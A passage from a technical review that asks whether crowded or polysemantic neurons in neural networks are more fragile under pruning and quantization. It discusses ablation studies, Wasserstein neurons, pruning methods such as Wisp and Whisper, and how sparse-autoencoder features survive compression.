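Adding the sixth feature to the pentagon fixes two coordinates and a bias, so the coefficient λ rises by 3/2. The hexagon therefore needs about 21% more bits per weight, according to Urdshals and colleagues' formula. But the solution in the middle row has the same coefficient as the hexagon, even though it represents one feature fewer. Its sixth direction must stay at zero and its sixth bias at 1/12, and these requirements constrain the weights as much as a real feature does. The coefficient measures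 how tightly the task constrains the weights, which is related to the number of features but not the same.

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to a profile of parts because it estimates a separate coefficient for each attention head, in a small two-layer model with no MLPs. In the second layer, heads with higher coefficients tended to memorise more common token sequences, while heads with lower coefficients tended to follow simple procedures, such as matching brackets or continuing a repeated sequence. This fits the idea that parts with more content need more precision. But a memorised sequence isn't necessarily a feature, and the comparison involved no compression.

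Their results also depended on the text used for testing. On computer code, disturbing the heads that memorise sequences affected the loss much less than disturbing the heads that continue repeated ones. The weights had not changed, so the difference came from which of the heads' abilities were needed to predict the text.

### Importance can look like density

The toy network's loss gives a rough formula for the harm from silencing a neuron:

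$$\Delta L\approx\sum_i p_i\,I_i\,c_i^2$$

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of inputs on which feature *i* is active, *I*ᵢ is its importance and *c*ᵢ is the neuron's contribution to that feature's readout. Suppose a neuron supplies the whole readout of one feature, which has importance 1 and is active on 5% of inputs. Silencing the neuron causes a harm of 0.05. The harm is the same for a neuron that supplies the whole readout of ten features, each with importance 0.1 and active on 5% of inputs. It is also the same for a neuron that supplies the whole readout of one feature with importance 0.1 that is active on half of all inputs. The sum alone therefore can't distinguish these three neurons.

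The formula rests on several assumptions:

- **Separate effects.** Features that occur together must affect different outputs. If two features each add 0.5 to the same output at the same time, losing both costs 1² = 1, whereas adding the squares gives only 0.5.
- **Accurate readouts.** The network must have been right before the damage. Otherwise, silencing a neuron may remove an existing error and improve the result.
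- **No clipping.** The ReLU must not hide the change.
- **No replacement.** Other neurons must not make up for the loss.
- **Squared error.** The loss must be a weighted squared error. Language models minimise a different loss, under which a feature's importance can vary with the context.

For rounding, *c*ᵢ becomes the change in the readout that the rounding causes, which is usually much smaller than the neuron's whole contribution.

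A toy model in *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) shows a possible effect of inaccurate readouts. Its 128 × 128 "virtual weights" link features to one another, and superposition forces it to have some links the task doesn't need. Filtering out these links brought the loss below the intact model's. Crowded parts can thus contain connections that do more harm than good, but compression can't easily remove only these, because one stored weight can affect many virtual ones.

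Importance may also work directly against a link between crowding and fragility. In Scherlis and colleagues' toy model, a limited space is best used by giving the most important features a dimension each, letting less important ones share and dropping the rest. The amount of sharing depends on the features' kurtosis (here without subtracting 3, unlike in the score for weights), which is high for rarely active features. At a kurtosis of 3 or below, no features share. At a kurtosis of 11, a feature gets a whole dimension if its importance is above a certain threshold, half a dimension at 60% of the threshold and nothing at 20% or below.

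At this optimum, taking a little capacity away from any feature that shares a dimension increases the loss by the same amount. For a feature with its own dimension, the increase is at least as large, and it is four times as large if the feature's importance is twice the threshold. Rounding isn't the same as losing capacity, but the calculation makes it doubtful that sharing alone would put a dimension at the top of a sensitivity profile.

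### Backups can hide density

A network can also spread each feature over several neurons. Suppose that *n* equally important and equally common features pass through *m* neurons, and that each feature relies equally on *k* of them. Each neuron then serves *kn*/*m* features and contributes 1/*k* to each readout. By the formula for harm, silencing it costs

$$\frac{kn}{m}\cdot\frac{1}{k^2}=\frac{n/m}{k}$$

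times as much as silencing a neuron that is the only source of one such feature. Harm rises with density, *n*/*m*, but falls with the number of neurons that share the work.

Shi and colleagues describe a network close to this case, which Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained in 2026 to process 100 features with 50 neurons. Each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. With *k* = 6, the formula gives a harm of a third:

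| Type of neuron | Features served | Share of each readout | Relative harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, with no backup | 2 | All | 2 |
| Dedicated, with no backup | 1 | All | 1 |
| Shared, with six neurons per feature | 12 | One sixth | 0.33 |

The neuron with the most features is the least fragile because averaging protects it from rounding errors. If a readout averages six neurons whose errors are independent, the variance of the readout's error is a sixth of the variance of one neuron's error.

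It isn't clear how often training produces such an arrangement. With ordinary squared error, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's network handled half the features and dropped the rest. The spread-out solution appeared when they used a loss that penalized large errors more heavily. Language models are trained with neither loss, so the experiment shows that heavy sharing and sturdiness can occur together, but not that they usually do.

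### What each side predicts

Both sides could be partly right, since density and importance can each raise a neuron's fragility. The two explanations predict different results in experiments that hold density or importance fixed, or that measure more than the average damage.

| Experiment | If density drives fragility | If importance and backups drive it |
|---|---|---|
| Compare neurons matched for total importance and backups | Neurons with more features suffer more from rounding | The number of features makes little difference |
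| Change the test text | The ranking stays broadly the same | The ranking follows the features that the text contains |
| Silence neurons that share features, separately and then together | The separate harms roughly add up | The joint harm is much larger than the sum |
| Lower the precision step by step | Crowded parts fail at a higher number of bits | The order of failure has no consistent relation to the number of features |

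If a feature is spread evenly over six neurons, silencing any one of them alone removes 1/36 of the feature's full value, so the six separate losses add up to 1/6. Silencing all six together removes the full value, which is six times as much.

The experiment with falling precision needs care because features may fail gradually. The halfway rule in the pentagon makes each feature vanish at a definite point, but *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) reports that real features blur gradually.

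Recording the harm on each input separately could help even when the average harm is the same. In the example above, silencing the neuron with one important feature causes a loss of 1 on 5% of inputs. If the ten minor features occur independently, silencing their neuron spreads the same total harm over about 40% of inputs, mostly in losses of 0.1.

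## Are fragile neurons more polysemantic?

Researchers studied a version of this question in image classifiers years before anyone asked it about language models. Labelled images gave them a crude but easy-to-compute measure of how many things a neuron responds to. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) switched off one unit at a time in three networks and recorded how much the loss rose. A unit is a single neuron or, in a convolutional network, a feature map, which applies the same weights at every position in the image. They compared the rise in loss with the unit's class selectivity, measured with the same index that CCMAS uses. This index is close to 1 for a unit that responds to one class. If polysemantic units are fragile, switching off units with low selectivity should raise the loss more.

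On handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and harm was 0.095, almost zero. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so less selective units tended to matter more. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, selective units mattered no more than unselective ones. The CIFAR-10 result deserves more weight than the ImageNet one because the selectivity index works better with few classes. A unit that responds equally to two classes and to no others scores 0.998 if there are 1,000 classes but 0.8 if there are ten.

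Even so, the CIFAR-10 result is weak evidence that polysemantic units are fragile. Most of the correlation came from early layers, where a unit with low selectivity may respond to a single feature that many classes share, such as a horizontal edge. Selectivity also rose with depth while the harm from ablation fell, which would produce a negative correlation across the network even if the two were unrelated within each layer. Morcos and colleagues repeated the tests with mutual information, which is high for units that carry information about several classes, and it predicted harm no better than selectivity did.

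Their comparison between networks is some evidence against the proposal. Batch normalisation, a training technique that rescales each unit's activations, made units less selective and more informative about the classes as a whole, but the networks that used it withstood the loss of many units better. We would expect this if networks that share neurons between features also store each feature in several neurons, like the toy network that spread each feature over six.

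An average over all classes can also hide most of the harm from removing a unit. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, recorded accuracy for each class separately. In a version of AlexNet that recognises 365 kinds of places, one unit responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

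Removing selective units did the most harm to a single class, while removing unselective units tended to do slightly more harm overall. Both results are compatible with Morcos and colleagues' findings and resemble the toy example, where removing either of two neurons causes the same average harm in different ways.

The size of a unit's weights predicted both kinds of harm. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) likewise reports that a unit's incoming weights indicate its importance. Any test of whether fragile units are more polysemantic therefore has to control for weight size, since fragile units may simply have larger weights.

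Switching off one unit at a time also makes a unit with a good backup look unimportant. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), a follow-up to the 2018 work confirmed the results for single units but found selectivity mildly beneficial when several units were removed together. Leavitt and Morcos then instead added a term to the training loss that controls how selective the units become. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) explains that they made this change because ablation can show whether a trained network relies on a selective unit, but not whether the network had to learn one. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that selectivity matters mainly in the early epochs. This line of work thus moved away from the question of which units in a trained network are fragile.

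*Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (Siam and Tausif-Ul-Islam, 2026) describes a similar experiment on language models specialised for mathematics or code. Removing the neurons least selective for the target task harmed that task less than removing random neurons, a result close to Zhou and colleagues' finding for single classes. But a neuron selective for mathematics isn't necessarily monosemantic, since it could respond to several unrelated features that all occur in mathematics.

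### What pruning does to interpretable units

If unneeded weights add unrelated features to a unit, removing those weights should make the unit easier to interpret. Frankle and Bau (2019) tested this in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks* on ResNet-50, an image classifier. They removed 20% of the weights, reset the rest to their values from early in training, retrained the network and repeated the cycle. After each round, they counted the units that matched a labelled concept, such as a colour or an object. A unit matched if the overlap between its most active image regions and the regions labelled with the concept was more than 5% of their combined area.

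The number of interpretable units barely changed until fewer than 16.8% of the weights remained, and then it fell along with accuracy. With 89% of the weights gone, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable units were still interpretable, and about 70% of those still recognised the same concept, so a little over half of the originally interpretable units kept their concept. Pruning didn't make the network more interpretable at any stage, which is evidence against the idea that surplus weights obscure what units represent. However, a unit counts as interpretable if it matches one concept well enough, whatever else it responds to, so the number could stay the same while polysemanticity changed.

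*Concept-Monitor* (2023) reports that the number of interpretable neurons rose after each round of pruning. This doesn't conflict with Frankle and Bau's finding, because they counted neurons after retraining, while *Concept-Monitor* counted them after resetting the weights to their initial values and before retraining.

A later bachelor's thesis, Plettscher's *Influence of Pruning on Polysemanticity in Artificial Neural Networks*, measured polysemanticity more directly. Plettscher generated toy data with known features and counted how many of them each neuron represented. A neuron counted as representing a feature if a small change in the feature could shift the neuron's activation by more than a set amount. Plettscher then removed the neurons with the smallest average input weights and retrained the network, expecting the remaining neurons to take on the lost features. The effect was unclear,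 and in some cases the remaining neurons ended up representing fewer features on average.

That fall is a little surprising, because removing neurons with small weights should by itself raise the average number of features per neuron. Such neurons respond weakly to every feature, so they tend to count as representing few of them. Retraining must have more than offset this increase where polysemanticity fell. The thesis covers how pruning changes polysemanticity, but not whether the polysemantic neurons were fragile to begin with. With the features known, one could test this by silencing each neuron before retraining and comparing the harm with its feature count.

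### Wasserstein neurons

In *Wasserstein Distances, Neuronal Entanglement, and Sparsity*, Sawmya, Kong and colleagues (2024) came closer to a direct test in language models. They ran text through Pythia and Llama models and recorded each MLP neuron's outputs before any activation function. For most neurons, the histogram of these outputs is roughly bell-shaped, but for a few it is very irregular, with several humps or a long tail.

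To measure the irregularity, Sawmya and colleagues rescaled each neuron's outputs to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 and computed their Wasserstein distance from a standard bell curve:

$$W=\int_0^1\left|F^{-1}(z)-\Phi^{-1}(z)\right|dz$$

Here *F*⁻¹(*z*) is the value below which a share *z* of the neuron's outputs fall, and Φ⁻¹(*z*) is the corresponding value for the bell curve. In effect, the formula sorts the outputs, pairs them with equally many sorted draws from a bell curve, and averages the gaps. A neuron with only two equally common outputs has a distance of 0.54. In Llama-2-7B, a randomly chosen neuron had a distance of 0.050, and one of the most irregular had 0.524. Sawmya and colleagues call neurons with unusually large distances Wasserstein neurons. They found some in every gate and up projection of Llama-2-7B but in only some of the down projections.

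They also measured how strongly a neuron separates similar inputs, which they call mapping difficulty:

$$\mathrm{MD}=\operatorname*{mean}_{i<j}\;\frac{|y_i-y_j|/N_y}{\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert/N_x}$$

Each *x* is an input vector and each *y* is the neuron's output for it. *N*ₓ is the largest distance between any two inputs, and *N*ᵧ is the median distance between two outputs. If two inputs are half the maximum distance apart and their outputs are the median distance apart, the pair contributes 2 to the average. If the inputs are a fifth of the maximum distance apart and the outputs are three times the median distance apart, it contributes 15. Sawmya and colleagues call neurons with high mapping difficulty "entangled".

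The two measures select mostly the same neurons. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, a follow-up by several of the same researchers, compared the top 1% of neurons by each measure in every gate projection of Llama 3.1 8B. The neurons on both lists made up 67–83% of those on either list. Replacing mapping difficulty with the histogram's asymmetry cut the overlap to 24–53%.

Some of this agreement is built into the formulas. Suppose that all inputs are equally far apart, so similarity between them has no effect. For a neuron whose outputs follow a bell curve, the average gap between two outputs is 1.18 times the median gap. If the neuron instead sends 10% of its inputs to a second hump, ten standard deviations from the first, the average gap is about 2.2 times the median. The irregular histogram alone nearly doubles the mapping difficulty. However, Sawmya and colleagues show one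 neuron in Pythia-1.4B that sends fairly similar inputs almost as far apart as its range allows, so the separation is real in at least some cases.

### Pruning the most irregular neurons

In Llama-3-8B, Sawmya and colleagues used SparseGPT to prune the weights of only 3% of the neurons in every MLP matrix. Perplexity rose far more when they chose the neurons with the largest Wasserstein distances than when they chose neurons at random. It also rose more than when they chose the neurons with the highest average outputs, the most variable outputs or the largest weights. The difference grew as they removed more of each neuron's weights. At 95% sparsity and above, pruning the neurons with the largest Wasserstein distances made performance collapse on tests that included reasoning and mathematics, while pruning random neurons did not.

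This is good evidence that an irregular output distribution predicts fragility under pruning. Larger weights can't explain the fragility here, though they might in the image classifiers. In one layer of Pythia-1.4B, only one neuron was in both the top 3% by distance and the top 3% by average weight. Wasserstein neurons had slightly smaller weights than average. SparseGPT therefore removed about 6% more of their weights than average when it pruned that layer to 80% sparsity, which may account for some of their fragility.

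Leaving these neurons untouched doesn't help, however. Sawmya and colleagues pruned Llama-2-7B to the same overall sparsity with and without exempting them:

| Overall sparsity | Perplexity, all neurons pruned equally | Top 3% left intact | Top 10% left intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.22 | 6.26 | 6.52 |
| 70% | 12.73 | 14.70 | 19.48 |
| 80% | 33.26 | 40.40 | 79.53 |

If the top 3% keep all their weights, the other neurons must go from 80% to 82.5% sparsity, which does more harm than the exemption prevents. The two experiments are compatible. Leaving a neuron fully intact takes many weights from the others, and milder protection might have helped overall. Still, these neurons would rank as less fragile if fragility were measured by the benefit of leaving them intact than by the harm of pruning only them. There was a similar disagreement for layers between compressing a single layer and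 restoring it.

### Dividing a neuron's inputs among experts

Sawmya and colleagues developed a method called Sparse Expansion to find out why these neurons are hard to prune. It sorts the inputs to a matrix into 16 clusters of similar vectors and makes 16 copies of the matrix, called experts. SparseGPT then prunes each copy using only the inputs from one cluster. When the model runs, each input goes to the copy for its cluster. If a neuron is hard to prune because it has to handle very different inputs, dividing the inputs among copies should make it easier to prune.

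It helped, and Wasserstein neurons benefited most. At 90% sparsity, the irregular Llama-2-7B neuron with a distance of 0.524 reproduced its original outputs 77% better than with ordinary SparseGPT. The random neuron with a distance of 0.050 improved by 18%.

The outputs also became more regular within each cluster. In an up projection of Pythia-1.4B, Sawmya and colleagues computed each neuron's distance within each cluster and averaged the results, giving larger clusters more weight. Among the 10% of neurons with the largest distances, 98% had a lower distance after the split, and the median fall was 42%. Among all neurons, the figures were 68% and 19%. Some of that contrast would appear for any set of extreme neurons, because their distances had the most room to fall.

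Mapping difficulty changed much less, falling in 96% of the same top tenth but only by a median of 9%. The split therefore removed much of the irregularity in the outputs but little of what Sawmya and colleagues define as entanglement.

A polysemantic neuron would be expected to improve this way if its unrelated features ended up in different clusters. But a monosemantic neuron with a single on-off feature could improve in the same way. If one cluster contains the inputs with the feature and the other 15 contain the inputs without it, the neuron's outputs within each cluster vary around a single value, so the distance falls and the pruned copies' task becomes easier.

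### From "entangled" to "polysemantic"

Sawmya and colleagues assume that every neuron is polysemantic to some degree, but they don't count how many features any neuron responds to. Their argument for a link starts from superposition. As a layer represents more features, the features' directions become more alike, and some neurons must still separate them. This is a reason to expect entangled neurons in a layer with many features, but those neurons need not respond to several unrelated features. For example, a neuron that cleanly separates one feature from its closest neighbours would have a high mapping difficulty and be monosemantic.

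A large Wasserstein distance could even be a sign of fewer features. Take a neuron that adds up several independent features, each equally strong and present in half of all inputs. The sum of many independent contributions approaches a bell curve, so the distance falls as the number of features grows:

| Features the neuron adds up | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.16 |
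| 100 | 0.05 |

By this estimate, the fragile neuron in Llama-2-7B appears to have one feature and the random neuron about 100. These numbers are not literal counts, because real features are rarer, differ in strength and often occur together. A neuron that responds strongly to two or three rare, unrelated features would also have an irregular histogram. But the simplest model goes against the proposal, so treating the distance as a measure of polysemanticity requires separate evidence.

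For each neuron in a layer of Pythia-1.4B, Sawmya and colleagues counted how many bell curves, from one to 16, best described its output histogram without needless complexity. If each curve came from a different feature and Sparse Expansion worked by separating the features, neurons with more curves should have improved more. But the number of curves explained at most 0.1% of the variation in improvement (R² ≤ 0.001). The Wasserstein distance was the best predictor they tried, ahead of the mean and variance of the outputs.

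This is a problem for the simplest account of why splitting helps, but the number of features may still matter. Counting humps is a poor way to count features, because one on-off feature produces two humps, three such features of different strengths can produce eight, and a hundred weak ones blur into a single hump.

Another experiment comes closer to relating features to pruning error. At 80% sparsity in Pythia-1.4B, Sawmya and colleagues counted how many perpendicular directions were needed to capture 90% of the variance in each cluster's inputs. The lowest error any cluster achieved rose with this number. Like effective rank, though, the count can't detect superposition. It also describes inputs that every neuron in the matrix shares, so it can't show whether one neuron has more features than another.

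A better test would be to count the SAE features that involve each neuron and check whether Wasserstein neurons have more than other neurons of similar importance. No published study seems to have done this.

### Neurons that separate function words

*Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* studies what Wasserstein neurons do and treats their separation of similar inputs as distinct from superposition. It focuses on negative values because, in several of the models, much of the irregularity lies there. In a gated MLP, SiLU turns a gate value of −1 into −0.27 and −5 into −0.03, so two inputs with negative gate values can still have different effects.

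The researchers replaced negative gate values with zero in the 1% of neurons with the largest Wasserstein distances in each layer. For comparison, they did the same to the neurons with the smallest distances, adding more until perplexity had risen by the same amount, which took 20–50% of the neurons. They then tested grammar with two sets of sentence pairs, TSE and BLiMP, in which the model should give the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. Eight other benchmarks covered science questions, common sense, reading and truthfulness.

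| Model | Neurons clamped | Points lost on TSE | Points lost on BLiMP | Average points lost on general tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Top 1% | 29.2 | 3.7 | 3.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Bottom 40% | −1.5 | −0.3 | 10.6 |
| Mistral 7B | Top 1% | 30.0 | 5.4 | 1.0 |
| Mistral 7B | Bottom 50% | −2.6 | 0.5 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | Top 1% | 6.2 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | Bottom 20% | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

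Negative numbers in the table are gains. In Llama and Mistral, clamping the Wasserstein neurons reduced TSE accuracy to about 55% (guessing gives 50%). Clamping the much larger group left grammar performance almost unharmed but did far more damage to performance on the general tasks. In Qwen3, the difference between the two groups was much smaller on grammar and disappeared on the general tasks.

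The results for Llama and Mistral suggest that Wasserstein neurons are specialised, which seems at odds with the idea that they are the most polysemantic. But the groups compared differed in size as well as in output distribution. The control group in Llama was 40 times as large, and lightly damaging thousands of neurons may affect different abilities from heavily damaging a few, whatever their output distributions. Damaging a random 1% of neurons had almost no effect on either kind of task, so damage to a small group doesn't automatically harm grammar. A stronger control would be another 1% of neurons that raised perplexity just as much when damaged.

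Individual neurons also look fairly specialised. For each of several neurons in Pythia-1.4B, the researchers found the token pairs that the neuron separates most strongly relative to the distance between its inputs. One neuron separates "and" from various other tokens, while others pick out numbers, past-tense verbs or punctuation. Each of these is close to a single feature. But the researchers chose the examples for their clear patterns, and a neuron's most strongly separated pairs could all come from its dominant feature even if the neuron has several weaker ones.

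The grammar experiment clamped only negative values. Replacing the same neurons' positive values with zero did more harm than replacing their negative ones, so the experiment covers the less important part of what they do. A neuron could use different negative values to separate "for" from "the" and positive values to respond to something unrelated, which would make it polysemantic even though its negative side is specialised in grammar.

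The affected tokens suggest a simpler explanation for the fragility. In Llama 3.1 8B, the clamp made determiners, punctuation, auxiliaries and particles especially hard to predict compared with the control, but not nouns, verbs or adjectives. Determiners and punctuation occur in nearly every sentence, so Wasserstein neurons may be fragile just because a few features are in constant use. The formula for the harm from silencing a neuron allows for this.

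Clamping the Wasserstein neurons in only the first four layers of Llama increased the error by 20% on words such as "any" and "ever", which usually need a negation. Clamping them in later groups of layers had much weaker effects, so some of the harm may also come from the neurons' depth in the network rather than from what they do.

### Pruning methods built on the finding

If Wasserstein neurons are fragile because they separate similar inputs, a pruning method that preserves this separation should work better. *The Sparsity Whisperer* (Kong, Subramanian et al., August 2026) introduces three such methods and applies them only to the gate and up projections, where Wasserstein neurons are most common.

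Wisp is the simplest. It replaces the input norm in Wanda's score with the norm of the differences between randomly paired inputs:

$$S_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\cdot\lVert \Delta X_j\rVert_2$$

Wisp+ chooses pairs of inputs separately for each neuron. It takes the 0.5% of pairs whose outputs are farthest apart relative to the distance between their inputs, and protects the weights on the input channels that differ most within those pairs. Whisper modifies SparseGPT so that it mainly preserves differences between outputs instead of the outputs themselves.

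All three improved on the methods they modify. The gains were small at 50% sparsity and much larger at 65%, where perplexity was as follows:

| Method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 18.81 | 11.33 | 36.48 |
| Wisp, random pairs | 14.61 | 9.59 | 34.90 |
| Wisp, most similar pairs | 14.14 | 9.33 | – |
| Wisp+ | 13.17 | 9.04 | 30.09 |
| SparseGPT | 10.64 | 8.41 | 14.51 |
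| Whisper | 9.46 | 7.54 | 13.07 |

Wisp's success is weak evidence about Wasserstein neurons, however, because Wisp is nearly the same as using the variance of each input. If an input has mean *m* and variance *v*, Wanda's norm depends on the average square of the input, *m*² + *v*. The difference between two random values of the input has an average square of 2*v*, because the means cancel. Wisp is therefore Wanda with the mean removed, apart from a constant factor that doesn't affect the ranking. For example, an input that is almost always 50 gets a high score from Wanda but a score near zero from Wisp.

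Kong and colleagues derive this equivalence and confirm it in practice. In all nine combinations of Llama 2 model and sparsity they tested, a version of Wisp that simply subtracts the mean came within 0.05 of the original's perplexity. Neither version measures whether any two inputs are similar. Whisper has the same kind of equivalent, based on the covariance of the inputs.

Pairing each input with its nearest neighbour instead of a random input lowered perplexity a little further at 65% sparsity, and choosing pairs for each neuron lowered it again. Random pairs alone gave about three quarters of Wisp+'s total improvement over Wanda in Llama 2 7B and 13B, but only a quarter in Llama 3.1 8B, so choosing pairs for each neuron can matter a good deal.

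The location of the gains also fits the motivation. When Kong and colleagues pruned one type of matrix at a time in Llama 2 7B, Wisp+ helped most in the gate projections and made the down projections worse. But improving the model did not always mean better preserving the behaviour of Wasserstein neurons. In a gate projection of Llama 3.1 8B, only Wisp+ preserved those neurons' mapping difficulty clearly better than Wanda did. Wisp preserved it about as well as Wanda, although Wisp usually gave the whole model a lower perplexity.

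## Which features does compression damage?

Output histograms and mapping difficulty describe how a neuron behaves but don't identify the features it responds to. SAEs let researchers study features more directly, by listing a model's features, compressing the model and checking which features are still recognisable. If crowding makes parts of a model fragile, features that share their space with many others should be among the first lost.

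### Two ways to follow a feature

One method is to train a new SAE on the compressed model and look for the original features in it. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) did this for pruned models in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, comparing feature directions between the original and new dictionaries. They counted a feature as surviving if it and a feature in the new dictionary were each other's closest match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

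The other design runs one SAE, trained on the original model, on both models with the same text. In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Evan Duan correlated each feature's activations in the two models, token by token. A feature survived if the correlation was above 0.9, was "degraded" between 0.5 and 0.9, and was "damaged" below 0.5.

The designs can give different results for the same feature. If compression leaves a feature's direction unchanged but makes its activations noisier, a new SAE may find the same direction even though the correlation drops below 0.9. If compression rotates the direction by 60 degrees, a new SAE will have no close match for it. The original SAE would still pick up half of the signal, and correlation ignores scale, so the feature could count as surviving under the correlation test.

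### Rare features in pruned models

Borobia and colleagues pruned three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters and trained SAEs on the residual stream near the middle of each. They sorted the original features into five equal groups by firing rate, the share of tokens on which a feature is active.

| Model and pruning | Perplexity before and after | Rarest fifth surviving | Most frequent fifth surviving |
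|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, Wanda, 30% | 17.7 → 20.9 | 95.7% | 56.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Wanda, 50% | 17.7 → 53.1 | 91.3% | 22.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, magnitude, 50% | 17.7 → 2,583 | 77.2% | 1.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B, Wanda, 30% | 410 → 489 | 86.7% | 55.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B, magnitude, 30% | 410 → 2,359 | 26.5% | 13.0% |
| Gemma 3 1B, magnitude, 30% | 64.2 → 333 | 76.0% | 14.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B, Wanda, 50% | 64.2 → 34,020 | 65.2% | 0.6% |

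Rare features survived better than common ones in every row. The top row is the most useful because that model still worked almost as well as it did before pruning, whereas several of the other rows are for models that pruning had badly damaged.

In the study, the rank correlation between firing rate and survival was −1.0 in 11 of 17 conditions. This correlation is calculated over five group averages, so −1.0 means only that survival fell at every step from the rarest group to the most frequent. Survival rates of 50.4%, 50.3%, 50.2%, 50.1% and 50.0% would also give −1.0. Five groups can fall in 120 orders, so if the order were random, a perfect ordering in either direction would have a probability of 2/120, or about 0.017.

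Individual features are harder to predict. A predictor that used firing rate and sparsity had an AUC of about 0.80. AUC is the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen non-survivor, so random guessing scores 0.5. Sparsity probably accounts for some of that 0.80, since features survive light pruning better than heavy pruning.

Borobia and colleagues suggest that compression damages frequent features more because they carry generic information in weights that many features share. This would be a form of the crowding idea in which features share weights. But they didn't measure how many weights any two features share.

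### Did the dictionaries match because they started alike?

The survival rates are surprisingly high given how poorly SAEs usually agree. When Borobia and colleagues trained SAEs on the same model from different random seeds, only 1.1–3.9% of the features matched, compared with 50–80% between an original model and a lightly pruned one. They take this gap as evidence of real effects of pruning. However, they used seed 0 for the comparisons with pruned models, so both SAEs presumably began from the same random directions. Two features could then match partly because neither had moved far from its starting direction.

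At 50% Wanda sparsity, Gemma 3 1B could no longer predict text, yet 30.6% of its features still matched those of the intact model. Two SAEs trained on the intact model from different seeds matched on only 2.7% of features. This suggests that matches don't depend mainly on what a model represents, because if they did, the two SAEs trained on the intact model should have had the higher match rate.

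*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect such an effect. It reports that an SAE's training loss levels off early while its directions remain near their random starting points. SAEs forced to keep every direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its start explained only about 6% less variance. If two directions each keep a similarity of 0.84 with a common start and otherwise drift in unrelated ways, their similarity to each other is 0.84², or about 0.7, which is enough for a match.

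A shared initialization would probably favour rare features. The SAEs in the pruning study keep only the 64 largest activations for each token, and training adjusts a feature mainly on the tokens where its activation is among those 64. Rare features therefore get fewer adjustments and may stay closer to their initial values. They would then survive better even if pruning affected all features equally.

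The directions of rare dictionary entries may not mean much in any case. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some far more common than others. TopK SAEs, the type used for the pruned models, recovered 43% of the features, and three other types recovered 7–9%. All four recovered mostly the common features. The SAEs in the pruning study also had little data for learning rare features, since they trained on only 1.5 million tokens, repeated many times.

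Using the same seed for both SAEs is still a sensible way to stop random differences between dictionaries from hiding the effect of pruning, but it needs a different baseline. One check would be to match the original model's SAE from seed 0 with the pruned model's SAE from seed 1. Borobia and colleagues trained three to five SAEs per condition, so this would need no new training. Very few features would match, but the check would show whether rare features still matched more often than common ones.

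### Do the survivors matter more?

The same study tested whether surviving features have more influence on the model's output. The researchers zeroed each of the 100 best-matched and 100 worst-matched features in turn, put the SAE's reconstruction back into the model and measured how far the next-token probabilities moved. In the original Gemma 3 1B, the average shift (a KL divergence) was 0.695 for the well-matched features and 0.696 for the poorly matched ones. The two groups differed by at most 1.2% in every model.

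Borobia and colleagues conclude that survival doesn't predict importance, but their test may not have been sensitive enough to detect a relationship. A shift of 0.7 is very large for removing one feature out of 9,216. The SAE left 36.7% of the variance in the activations unexplained, so inserting its reconstruction would change the predictions even with every feature in place. If the shifts are measured relative to the untouched model, as seems likely, both averages include this reconstruction error, which could hide the effect of any single feature. Zeroing a feature that never fires on the 64 test prompts would also have no effect.

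### The same features at fewer bits

Duan's design does not require matching dictionaries, because the SAE never changes. Duan rounded the weights of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B with RTN and read the residual stream at one layer of each.

| Bits | Gemma-2-2B: change in perplexity | Gemma-2-2B: survived / damaged | Pythia-70M: change in perplexity | Pythia-70M: survived / damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
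| 8 | +2.6% | 99.1 / 0% | +1.0% | 98.3 / 0% |
| 7 | −5.6% | 81.3 / 0% | +2.3% | 86.3 / 0% |
| 6 | +4.0% | 51.3 / 0% | +14.7% | 62.4 / 1.0% |
| 5 | +17.7% | 27.7 / 5.9% | +71.2% | 38.0 / 12.6% |
| 4 | +46.1% | 12.4 / 54.7% | +371% | 14.5 / 37.7% |

At 6 bits, 51.3% of Gemma's features survived, and the rest were all degraded, with none damaged. That percentage depends heavily on the correlation threshold. The median correlation was 0.903, so a threshold of 0.9 splits the features almost exactly in half. In Pythia at 6 bits, survival falls from 80.1% with a threshold of 0.8 to 44.4% with a threshold of 0.95.

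Between 8 and 6 bits, Gemma's feature survival rate fell by 48 points while its perplexity stayed within 6% of the original. A perplexity-based sensitivity profile made in that range could miss most of the change in the features.

However, Gemma's perplexity was suspiciously high even before compression. It was 458 when Duan split the text into separate blocks of 256 tokens, and 46 with a sliding window that gave the model more context. In the sliding-window test, rounding to 7 or 6 bits made the model better at predicting text. Duan suggests that rounding to 7 bits may act as mild regularisation. Another possibility is that the model wasn't working normally before compression. Borobia and colleagues measured a similar baseline perplexity of 410 for Gemma 2 2B, also with short contexts. The feature correlations are based on a like-for-like comparison, but the model may have been in an unusual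 state.

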